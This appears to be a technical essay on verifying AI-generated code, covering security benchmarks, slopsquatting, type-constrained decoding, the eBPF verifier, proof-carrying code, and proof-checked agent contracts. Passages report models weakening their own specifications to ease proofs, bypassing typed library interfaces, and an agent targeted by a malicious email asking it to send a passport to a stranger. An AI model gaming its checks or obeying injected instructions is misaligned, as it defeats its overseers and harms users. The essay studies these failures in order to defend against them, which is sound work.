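
The exploits cover 13 classes of weakness. Five are kinds of injection (into operating system commands, web pages, SQL, program code and log files). The others are access to files outside the intended folder, dangerous uploads, two kinds of faulty access control, badly protected credentials, poor input validation, excessive use of resources and mishandled errors. None of them requires a type error, so a CIL verifier would probably catch none of them. An allow list would help with a few. For instance, a program that cannot start other programs is safe from injected operating system commands.

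The benchmark's choice of languages explains part of this result. It covers Go, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, but not C#. All six are memory-safe in ordinary use, so memory errors had little chance to appear.

Veracode, a company that sells security scanning, tests models on C# as well as Java, JavaScript and Python. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks that test for four classes of weakness, including SQL injection, log injection and cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's script. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models pass 56% of the security tests on average, and this rate has not changed over the years of testing. GPT-5.5 did best in the summer 2026 round with 68%, and six of the eleven new models scored between 50% and 53%. In 2025, Veracode gave no separate figure for C#, reporting only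 that failure rates for C#, Python and JavaScript were between 38% and 45%.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday code, because Veracode chooses tasks that invite a weakness and gives the models no instructions about security. In Vero and colleagues' tests, a general reminder to follow good security practice considerably improved the results of the reasoning models they tried. Veracode also judges the programs with its own static analyser. Vero and colleagues avoided such tools because they produce false alarms and miss whole classes of fault.

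Such analysers are still useful alongside a type check, and so are language models. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) tested three language models and three analysers on ten real C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, hard-coded secrets and outdated dependencies. The models found a larger share of the vulnerabilities than the analysers, but neither kind of tool is guaranteed to find them all.

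None of these studies counts type errors in generated C#, so the evidence on how common they are has to come from other languages.

### Model and human commits compared

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could redo 212 small commits from eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Each model received the commit message and the affected file and had one attempt. The researchers replaced the human-written function with the model's version, then ran a static analyser and the project's tests. They also read the patches.

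The analyser reported 61 issues in the human code, 159 in GPT-4o's, 195 in Ministral3's and 97 in Qwen3-Coder's. Qwen3-Coder gave 44 empty or incomplete answers, so the analyser had less of its code to check.

| Issue | Human | GPT-4o | What would happen in ordinary C# |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cast | 34 | 64 | compile error, or an exception if the cast fails |
| Syntax or semantic error | 0 | 40 | compile error |
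| Undeclared name | 0 | 31 | compile error |
| Null dereference | 23 | 18 | exception |
| Uninitialised variable | 4 | 4 | compile error |
| Memory freed twice or used after freeing | 0 | 2 | does not arise, since the garbage collector frees memory |

Unsafe casts, which treat a value as if it had another type, make up 40% of the issues in GPT-4o's code, 37% in Ministral3's, 9% in Qwen3-Coder's and 56% in the human code. The projects had already accepted the human code, so a warning from the analyser does not always mean that something is wrong.

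Judging by the last column, the only faults left in C# would be exceptions from null references and failed casts. But these counts do not predict what a model would do in C#, where it has little reason to cast between pointer types as C programmers routinely do.

The researchers' own reading of the patches gives a different picture from the analyser, which looks mainly for this kind of fault. They judged 69 of GPT-4o's 212 patches correct. The other 143 failed for these reasons:

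| Reason | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 76 |
| Undeclared names, so the code did not compile | 29 |
| No change to the code | 15 |
| Only part of the problem fixed | 14 |
| Unrelated code deleted | 9 |

Undeclared names, which any type checker would report, account for about a fifth of the failures. The total share of type errors may be somewhat higher, because some of the wrong solutions may have contained other type errors. But most of the bad patches failed because they did the wrong thing.

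Tests often missed incorrect code. GPT-4o's code passed all 56 runnable FFmpeg test suites, yet only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches were correct. Many commits had no test for the behaviour they were supposed to change.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two models are small enough to run on a laptop. Current agents read the compiler's messages and try again, which none of these models could do. Compile errors should therefore make up a smaller share of the faults left in an agent's finished work.

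### Invented packages

Models sometimes tell a developer to install a package that does not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install the package, an attack known as slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. An earlier study found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones in 2024, so the open models have caught up while the best ones have hardly improved. All five models invented the same 104 names, which an attacker could use against customers of several companies at once.

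Static typing does not stop a model from recommending packages that don't exist. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the highest rate of nonexistent packages in Rust, a statically typed language, where they made up 63.1% of one very small model's recommendations. Larger models can also fail when the user supplies the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated an invented JavaScript package as real when asked for help with it.

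The figures for .NET are old. In early 2024, Lanyado asked four models "how to" questions about five programming platforms (*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*). *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports that GPT-4 named an invented package in 28.7% of its answers about .NET. Only 21.2% of the .NET cases were exploitable, because NuGet reserves some prefixes, such as "Microsoft", for their owners.

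If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, a C# build stops with an error and the agent has to find another package. Most invented names stay unregistered, at least for Python and JavaScript. Churilov found that someone registered about 1% of them within six months. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries later removed.

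A type check can't detect that an attacker has registered the package name, because the attacker can supply a package with exactly the methods the generated code calls, and the program then compiles and verifies. Verifying the package itself establishes only that its code is type-safe, and type-safe code can still steal passwords. The check may also come too late, because a NuGet package can contain build instructions that run while the project compiles, before the finished assembly is loaded. The operator therefore has to apply its list of approved packages before the build.

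### How much a verifier could remove

For honest mistakes in compiled C#, the share of serious faults that a CIL verifier removes is close to zero. Let $t$ be the share of faults that are type errors and $c$ the share of type errors that the compiler already catches. The verifier can then remove at most

$$t(1 - c).$$

GPT-4o's failed patches suggest that $t$, the share of faults that are type errors, is about 0.2, though those patches were in C. If the C# compiler catches 99% of type errors (an invented figure, and probably too low), the verifier removes at most 0.2% of all faults. For the weaknesses in BaxBench, $t$ is zero, so the verifier removes none of them, however good the compiler is.

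If a model writes CIL directly, no C# compiler is involved, so $c$ is zero and the verifier could remove the whole share $t$. The size of $t$ for model-written CIL is unknown, and the figures for C are a poor guide to it.

This calculation applies to accidental faults, so it is of little use for assessing hostile plug-ins. An attacker chooses which fault to put in, so a plug-in host needs the verifier even if models rarely forge an object reference by accident.

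### Turning other faults into type errors

A type check catches more faults when the program's types are more specific. *TypePilot* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2025) uses language models to write such types in Scala, a statically typed language. One instance of a model writes a program, another lists its vulnerabilities, and a third rewrites the program so that Scala's type system guards against them.

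In one task, a function searches for a file whose name the user supplies. The rewritten program defines a type `Filename`, and the search function accepts only values of that type. Callers can get one only through a method that checks the text against a pattern of permitted characters. This check still happens at run time, but the type system stops callers from skipping it.

Three models each attempted five tasks that invite injection. With an ordinary prompt, 1 of the 15 programs fully resisted injection. With a prompt that asked for safe code and good use of types, 6 did, and with TypePilot, 14 did. TypePilot also did better than a method in which the model plans the program before writing it, so the extra step alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

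But the test is small, and the researchers judged the programs by hand. At least one of their verdicts looks too harsh. The ordinary file-search program they print passes the name to `find` as a separate argument, so no shell interprets it and the injection they describe should not work. The pattern in the improved version permits full stops, so it accepts `..`, which means the parent folder. The type guarantees that the check runs, but not that the pattern is right.

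A plug-in host can use the same technique with CIL verification. In an earlier example, the gateway `OpenInput` took a string and tested whether it was a plain file name. If the host has many such methods, it can put the test in a class `InputName` with a private constructor and make every method require an `InputName`. A plug-in that passes a string instead fails verification, even if someone wrote its CIL by hand. The allow list still has to prevent plug-ins from calling the private constructor through reflection.

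Sternfeld and colleagues also had the models write code for Stainless, a tool that proves properties of Scala programs, but none could do so consistently. One program that compiled marked its functions with `@library`, which tells Stainless not to verify them. This is similar to the .NET Framework's request to skip verification. A host that checks generated code has to forbid such exemptions.

### Checking types while the model writes

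A language model writes a program one token at a time (a token is a piece of text, often a few characters long). At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one accordingly. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, added a type check to this step:

1. Pick a token $t$ according to the model's probabilities.
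2. Test whether the program so far, $s$, can still grow into a well-typed program if $t$ comes next.
3. If it can, keep $t$. Otherwise set the probability of $t$ to zero and pick again.

An ordinary type checker can't perform the test in step 2, because it expects a finished program. If $L$ is the set of well-typed programs, it decides whether $s \in L$. The new test has to decide whether $s$ is the beginning of some program in $L$, that is, whether it belongs to

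$$L^p = \{\, s \mid \text{there is an } s' \text{ with } ss' \in L \,\}.$$

In the experiment, CodeLlama 34B continued `parseInt(num` with `, 10)`. The syntax is correct, but `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string, so the type check rules out this continuation. It permits `.toString()`, because a search through the available operations finds that calling this method on a number gives a string. With the check in place, CodeLlama generated `.toString()` instead.

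Mündler and colleagues built the check for part of TypeScript and tested it on six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. Without it, 94% of compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. The check reduced compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks.

The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less. The relative gain was 3.5% when the models wrote new functions, 5.0% when they translated functions from Python, and 37% when they repaired programs that had not compiled. Generation typically took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

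Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, retested the method on the same six models and found that it usually made the programs worse. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed their tests. Biagiola and colleagues' figures are for their least random setting.

| Model and tasks | Mündler and colleagues: without check | With check | Biagiola and colleagues: without check | With check |
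|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 29.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 79.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 76.3 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 70.1 |

The two studies differ mainly in when they used the check. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without it and regenerated only the others. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program from the start, which exposed its false rejections. Without the check, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the check would have rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

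One of these programs counts palindromes and calls a function `isPalindrome` that it defines further down. TypeScript allows this, but the check does not support it. When the check blocks the name after `is`, the model continues with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeats itself until it runs out of time.

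Training the models to write programs that the check accepts narrowed the gap. Biagiola and colleagues also tried a syntax check for TOML, a configuration file format. When the check accepted all valid TOML, it improved results by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one.

False rejections do more harm while the model is writing a program than at load time, so a check that is suitably strict for load time could be too strict during decoding. A load-time verifier rejects a finished program with an error message, and the model can then revise it with the whole program in view. A check during decoding gives no explanation and pushes the model towards a less likely continuation, which may belong to a different and worse program.

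Package names are better suited to a check while the model writes the code, because a registry lists them all. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks them at this stage. A registry lookup still can't flag a name that an attacker has already registered.

Checking code as the model writes it also takes more work per language. Mündler and colleagues needed 11,249 lines of Python to cover part of TypeScript, while one CIL verifier works for every language that compiles to CIL. Their method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so only the model's operator can apply it. Someone running an open model could use it to reduce failed builds. A plug-in host doesn't control the model, and an assembly contains no proof of how its source code was written, so the host still has to verify the assembly.

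## Stronger properties checked before execution: eBPF, proof-carrying code and machine-written proofs

The CLI verifier misses most faults in generated code because it checks only type safety. Its method of rejecting any code it cannot prove safe would also work for other properties, such as whether all memory accesses stay in bounds, the program finishes, or a booking stays within a budget. Stronger properties are harder to prove, so either the checker has to do more work or someone has to help it.

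### What the Linux kernel checks

eBPF is a part of Linux that lets people add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. They usually write these programs in C or Rust and compile them to eBPF bytecode. When someone loads the bytecode, the kernel verifies it and then translates it into machine code. Errors are more serious here than in a .NET program, because a bad memory access can crash the whole machine and an endless loop can hang it.

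Like the CLI's verifier, the eBPF verifier simulates instructions without running them. eBPF instructions work on numbered registers instead of an evaluation stack, and the verifier tracks each register's type and the values it can hold. In an example from the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, a byte loaded from memory lies between 0 and 255, so multiplying it by 14 gives a value between 0 and 3,570. Branches narrow the range. If a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier treats it as at least 9 on one path and at most 8 on the other.

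These ranges let the verifier check memory accesses that the CLI leaves to run time. A program that reads a network packet must first compare addresses:

| Instruction | What the verifier records |
|---|---|
| `r4` = end of the packet | `r4` marks the end |
| `r3` = start of the packet | `r3` points into the packet, with no bytes known to be safe yet |
| `r5` = `r3` + 14 | `r5` points 14 bytes further on |
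| if `r5` > `r4`, jump away | on the other path, the first 14 bytes from `r3` are safe |
| `r0` = the two bytes at `r3` + 12 | bytes 12 and 13 are among the 14, so the read is safe |

Without the comparison, the last instruction fails verification. The program contains its own bounds test and the verifier checks that the test is strong enough, so the verifier can allow some of the pointer arithmetic that verifiable CIL excludes.

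*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the other aims of the check. A program must finish, release any locks and memory objects it has acquired, avoid errors such as division by zero, and fit on the kernel's small stack. It may also call only the kernel functions allowed for its kind of program, so a packet filter may have a different list from a program that traces system activity. eBPF thus combines a type check with an allow list, whereas .NET hosts have to add the allow list themselves.

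The eBPF documentation describes a first pass that rejects every loop, but *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that accepts bounded loops. Both rules reject a program that only branches to itself, although the equivalent CIL program passes verification.

Merging states where paths meet, as the CLI's verifier does, would lose many of these ranges. The eBPF verifier therefore follows each path separately and stops early only if an earlier, accepted state already covers the current one. This can take a long time, so the kernel rejects programs that exceed fixed limits on complexity.

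eBPF is not evidence that such a check can protect a plug-in host from attackers. Jia and colleagues explain that eBPF no longer aims to accept programs from unprivileged users, so the verifier now guards against mistakes in code that an administrator has chosen to load. According to Dasu and colleagues, the verifier has more reported vulnerabilities than any other component of eBPF.

### Safe programs that the kernel rejects

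Jia and colleagues collected 72 commits in which developers of popular eBPF projects had changed a safe program only to get it past the verifier. In 27, the program had exceeded a complexity limit, and the developers split or simplified it. In another 22, they got the compiler to produce bytecode that the verifier would accept, and in 15 they rewrote correct code to help the verifier track a value. The developers of BMC, a cache for a database server, needed seven programs for a job that conceptually takes two.

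In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections from developers' questions, bug reports and the kernel's own tests. The program had a real error in 191 cases. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct, and the fault lay with the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). The study covered only known rejections, so it does not measure what share of all safe programs the verifier rejects.

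The error messages give little help in fixing a program, because they identify the instruction where verification stopped, which may not be the source of the problem. In one case, a program correctly compared a pointer with the end of a packet, but the compiler merged two branches in a way that made the verifier treat the pointer as an ordinary number. The message pointed to a later read, on a line that was correct. The most common message in the collection had nine different causes.

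This matters for any scheme in which a model rewrites rejected code. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 75 broken programs with the kernel's log and allowed one attempt at each. Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22, GLM 5.2 repaired 28, and the very small Qwen2.5 3B repaired none. The researchers then replaced the log with output from their tool bpfix, which shows where the verifier lost the fact it needed, and the models repaired 38, 38 and 8 programs respectively. If a host sends rejected code back to a model, improving the messages may help as much as switching to a better model.

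### Heimdall: programs that pass and are still wrong

Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs in real eBPF programs that the kernel verifier accepts. One program, `bashreadline`, reserves 84 bytes for a record, fills in only part of it and sends all 84 to the user. The unfilled part held leftover stack data, including kernel addresses. Linux places its kernel at a random address to make attacks harder, and these bytes reveal where it is. By design, the kernel lets programs with certain privileges read unwritten stack memory. In verifiable CIL, the `localsinit` flag would have filled the record with zeros. Another program returns 2, which means "let the packet through" at one point in the network code but "drop it" at the point where this program runs. The bytecode represents both meanings as plain integers.

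A source language with more specific types can exclude such bugs. Dasu and colleagues therefore built Heimdall, which translates eBPF programs from C to Rust. The Rust programs use a library called Aya, whose types distinguish the two sets of return codes, for example. Heimdall works in six stages:

1. A language model translates the C program.
2. The Rust compiler and the kernel verifier check the translation, and the model repairs whatever they reject.
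3. A static analyser rejects code that gets around Aya's typed interface.
4. A tool simulates the bytecode of both programs with symbols in place of input values, which gives formulas for everything they output.
5. A solver called Z3 looks for an input on which the outputs differ. If none exists, the two programs are equivalent.
6. If Z3 finds such an input, the model decides whether the translation is wrong or the C program had a bug. A wrong translation goes back for repair, and a bug goes to the developer.

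Heimdall produced fully equivalent translations of 109 out of 115 programs, each taking 18 minutes and costing $3.04 on average. The other six were too complex, at least in part, for the simulation or the solver. Equivalence here assumes that calls to kernel functions succeed and that unwritten memory reads as zero. Without the second assumption, every translation that repaired a leak like the one in `bashreadline` would count as different from the original.

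The researchers also used 51 of the programs as a benchmark for generating verified code. They compared coding agents with and without Heimdall's checks. Without the checks, the agents received the C file and decided when to stop. The table gives the number of programs out of 51.

| Model | Agent alone: passes the kernel verifier | Agent alone: also passes the safety and equivalence checks | With Heimdall: passes all three |
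|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 6 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 5 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 2 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 3 | 35 |

Newer models have since replaced these, and the comparison is a little unfair to the unaided agents, which got no feedback from the last two checks. But it shows that a model can gain a lot from a strict checker, and that the kernel's verdict is weak evidence of whether a program does its job.

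Every model that Dasu and colleagues tested wrote programs that passed the kernel verifier while avoiding Aya's typed interface. Among 152 translations, ten rebuilt C's raw way of calling kernel functions or repeated an unsafe string read, and 21 ignored a result that could have reported an error. Nearly half read a configuration value directly from memory instead of through Aya's accessor, so the program could run with the default value instead of the one the user had set. The models were probably following the C code they were translating, but the effect is the same as when a model replaces a forbidden `add` with `Unsafe.Add`. A library's types protect a program only if something forces the program to use them, which is why Heimdall needs its third stage.

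### Proof-carrying code

The eBPF verifier has to find its own argument for a program's safety, inside the kernel and within strict limits. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in 1997, the producer finds the argument and attaches it to the program as a formal proof. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one because the checker follows the steps it receives instead of searching for them.

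Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a safe program that the eBPF verifier rejects. It stores two stack traces (lists of the functions in progress) one after the other in an array of 800 bytes. In simplified form:

```c
used = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf, 800, 0);
if (used < 0) return 0;
bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf + used, 800 - used, 0);
```

The third argument limits how many bytes the function writes, and the result is the number it wrote. If the first trace takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and can take up to 500, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. That limit is the same whatever the length of the first trace. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each register. It records 0 to 800 for the starting point and 0 to 800 for the length, adds them, and calculates that the second trace might reach byte 1,600.

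Proof-carrying code deals with this program in four steps.

1. The recipient sets a policy. Here, the kernel requires that programs write only inside the array.
2. The recipient applies the policy to this program, which gives a statement called the *proof obligation*. If $u$ is the length of the first trace, the obligation is

$$0 \le u \le 800 \;\Rightarrow\; u + (800 - u) \le 800.$$

3. The producer finds a proof of that statement by any method it likes.
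4. The recipient checks every step of the proof. If all are correct, verification continues. Otherwise the kernel rejects the program.

The actual proof works by contradiction. The kernel writes down the opposite of what it wants, namely that $u$ lies between 0 and 800 and the second trace ends after byte 800. The producer has to derive something false from this. A solver called cvc5 does so in 33 steps, which take up 852 bytes. Most of them deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The essential ones are these:

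| Step | Justification |
|---|---|
| The second trace starts at $u$ | removing the conversions |
| $u + (800 - u) = 800$ | algebra, which the checker repeats |
| The second trace ends at byte 800 at the latest | substituting the first line into the second |
| $800 > 800$ is false | calculation |
| The trace ends after byte 800 | part of the kernel's assumption |
| Contradiction | the last two lines cannot both hold |

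Suppose a dishonest producer changes the last line of the program to allow `900 - used` bytes. The second trace can now reach byte 900, so the obligation is false and has no correct proof. The old proof fails because the checker compares its assumption with the one the kernel wrote for this program. Inserting a line that claims $u + (900 - u) = 800$ also fails, because the checker does the algebra itself and gets 900. The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the producer or the solver.

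Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed adding such a system, called BCF, to Linux. The kernel's verifier runs as usual and requires a proof only where its own analysis is not enough. With proofs, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed. The proof checker in the kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, while solvers of the kind that finds the proofs have more than 500,000. The checker took about three seconds to check the largest proof, which was 8.4 megabytes.

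Other systems get their proofs in different ways. In Proof-Carrying BPF, by Cai and colleagues, the compiler produces all the proofs in advance and stores them in the program file, which is closer to Necula's original idea. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers annotate their C code, and a small checker then examines the annotated bytecode. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) infers the proofs from a richer set of types.

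The checker is now part of the trusted base, and even 5,000 lines of code can contain mistakes. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker and showed that forged proofs could get arbitrary unsafe programs past it. For some kinds of step, including one in the 33-step proof, the checker accepted the producer's conclusion without checking whether it followed. As with a faulty type verifier, repeated attempts could expose such a bug.

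Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof that it accepts only valid arguments. They wrote that proof in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. On a collection of 1,891 real proofs, Keel accepted every proof that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker had rejected. It also rejected the forgeries and ran 1.3 times as fast overall. But the guarantee still depends on the C compiler and on the part of the kernel that writes the obligation. If the kernel derives the wrong statement from the bytecode, Keel will still accept a valid proof of that statement.

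### What machine-written proofs change

A solver can find the proof about the 800-byte array by itself, but proofs of many useful properties need steps that solvers rarely find. To prove that a loop adds up a list correctly, for instance, someone has to provide an *invariant*, a statement that holds each time round the loop, such as "after $i$ rounds, the total equals the sum of the first $i$ elements". Longer programs need many invariants, and people had to write them by hand, which few companies thought worthwhile for ordinary software.

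Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, point out that models now find formal proofs at scale, and they cite a 2026 project in which a model developed a substantial proof that a compiler is correct. Models suit this work because the checker rejects any faulty proof and the model can try again. An agent could therefore write a program and its proof together, and the recipient would not have to trust either.

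Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, tried a version of this on ten small Python functions. Claude Sonnet 4 translated each function into WhyML, a language in which a program includes a specification (a formal statement of what it should do). An automatic prover then tried to show that the program met the specification. If the proof failed, the model received the error messages and revised its work, for up to ten attempts.

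| Functions | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| With simple conditions | 1.5 |
| With `for` loops | 4 |
| With `while` loops | 5.5 |

Only `bubble_sort`, a sorting routine, still failed after ten attempts, and the function that adds up a list needed all ten. About half of the errors came from missing knowledge, for example when the model called library modules that do not exist. These results are weak evidence of what current models can prove, because Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025 and such gaps are easy to fill.

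The method has two weaknesses that do not depend on the model's ability. The prover checks the WhyML translation, so a translation error can leave a fault in the Python program that the proof doesn't cover. The model also writes the specification, and Danial and Khan report that when it could not prove a complex one, it fell back on the simplest one available.

### Who decides what to prove

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be too weak. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is very short. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same elements as the input. If the model that writes the program also chooses the specification, it can make the proof easier by weakening the specification.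 The recipient therefore has to set the specification, as the kernel does when it generates the proof obligation for an eBPF program.

Ciliberto and colleagues apply this rule to agents that act on someone's behalf. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. A contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires a rating of at least 7 out of 10 for every hotel, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to the outside world. Before each action, such as a booking, the agent has to prove that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved and checks the proof.

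Let $C(s)$ mean that the situation $s$ satisfies the contract, and let $D(s, s')$ mean that the action could lead from $s$ to $s'$. In simplified form, the agent must prove that

$$C(s) \text{ and } D(s, s') \;\Rightarrow\; C(s')$$

for every situation $s$ that fits what the agent can see and every possible outcome $s'$. If the agent has already committed 900 euros and wants to book a hotel for up to 1,200, it would have to prove that $900 + 1200 \le 2000$, so the booking cannot go ahead. The agent must also prove that $D$ allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, the statement would be true of any action that $D$ doesn't cover, because it would have no outcomes to check.

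This works without judging the agent's motives. In one scene, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no qualifying rating. In another, a malicious email tells it to send the passport to a stranger. Both actions fail because the required statements are false. Ciliberto and colleagues have proved in Lean that the contract holds for every agent, however hostile, as long as their assumptions about the Airlock and its tools are correct. One assumption is that $D$ covers everything an action can do. If a hotel can add a fee that $D$ leaves out, the family may exceed its budget even though every proof was correct. The researchers have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time.

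The contract can also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but forgets to require matching dates and destinations. The agent can then prove that every step meets the contract and still deliver a useless trip. They suggest using another agent to draft the contract and search for outcomes that satisfy it but that nobody would want. This might catch the mismatched hotel, but people still have to recognise it as a problem. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes compact cryptographic proofs for agents' actions and also notes that a certificate shows that an action meets a specification, but not that the specification is the right one.

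This problem is more serious for some jobs than others. An operator can write one rule that generated programs may open only files in the input folder, and apply it to every task. But to require that the totals from forty spreadsheets are right, someone has to define which cells count, which may take as much thought as writing the program. Heimdall avoids the problem by using the old C program as the specification. The same approach would suit a pull request that is supposed to make a function faster without changing its results. It doesn't help with new features, and it preserves any unrecognised bugs in the old code.

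### Rules for a single task

Writing rules for a particular job can be worthwhile when many generated programs do that job. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python programs that control a simulated steel mill. The mill rolls a hot slab thinner in several passes, and the program chooses how much to reduce the thickness in each pass. The researchers then automatically audited 174 of these programs.

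The audit starts with 29 checks on the program text, in eight categories. Some, such as a ban on opening files, would suit any untrusted Python program, while others apply only to this mill. For example, a controller must consult the simulator's list of physically possible actions and take the slab's thickness into account. A general type checker could not contain such rules, because it treats a thickness like any other number. The audit also uses Z3 and random tests to check 11 requirements. It takes about 0.05 seconds per controller, so an operator could run it on every draft.

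Z3 proved that none of the 174 controllers ever rolls the slab thinner than the target, exceeds the mill's limit for one pass, or chooses a negative reduction. These safety proofs rely heavily on the list of possible actions, which the simulator enforces anyway, so they are probably better evidence about the list than about the controllers.

The controller with the best score passed the audit but failed on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, it had 3.400015 mm left to remove, but the mill allowed a pass of at most 3.4 mm. The remainder was therefore 0.000015 mm too large for the controller's final-pass rule, which applied only if one pass could finish the job. Another rule then set a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness did not change, and the controller repeated the request until time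 ran out. All three safety properties held throughout, but they would also hold for a controller that never touched the slab. Siboni and colleagues note that one more line in the specification would have caught the fault by requiring the controller to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass.

The audit tool was also faulty. An early version wrongly reported that it had proved, for 63 controllers, that a thicker slab always leads to a larger reduction. One of them was the best controller, which removes 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab. When the tool could not translate code for Z3, it kept using old values of the variables, so Z3 checked a different program. After the researchers fixed this, the tool could no longer prove the property for any of the 174 controllers.
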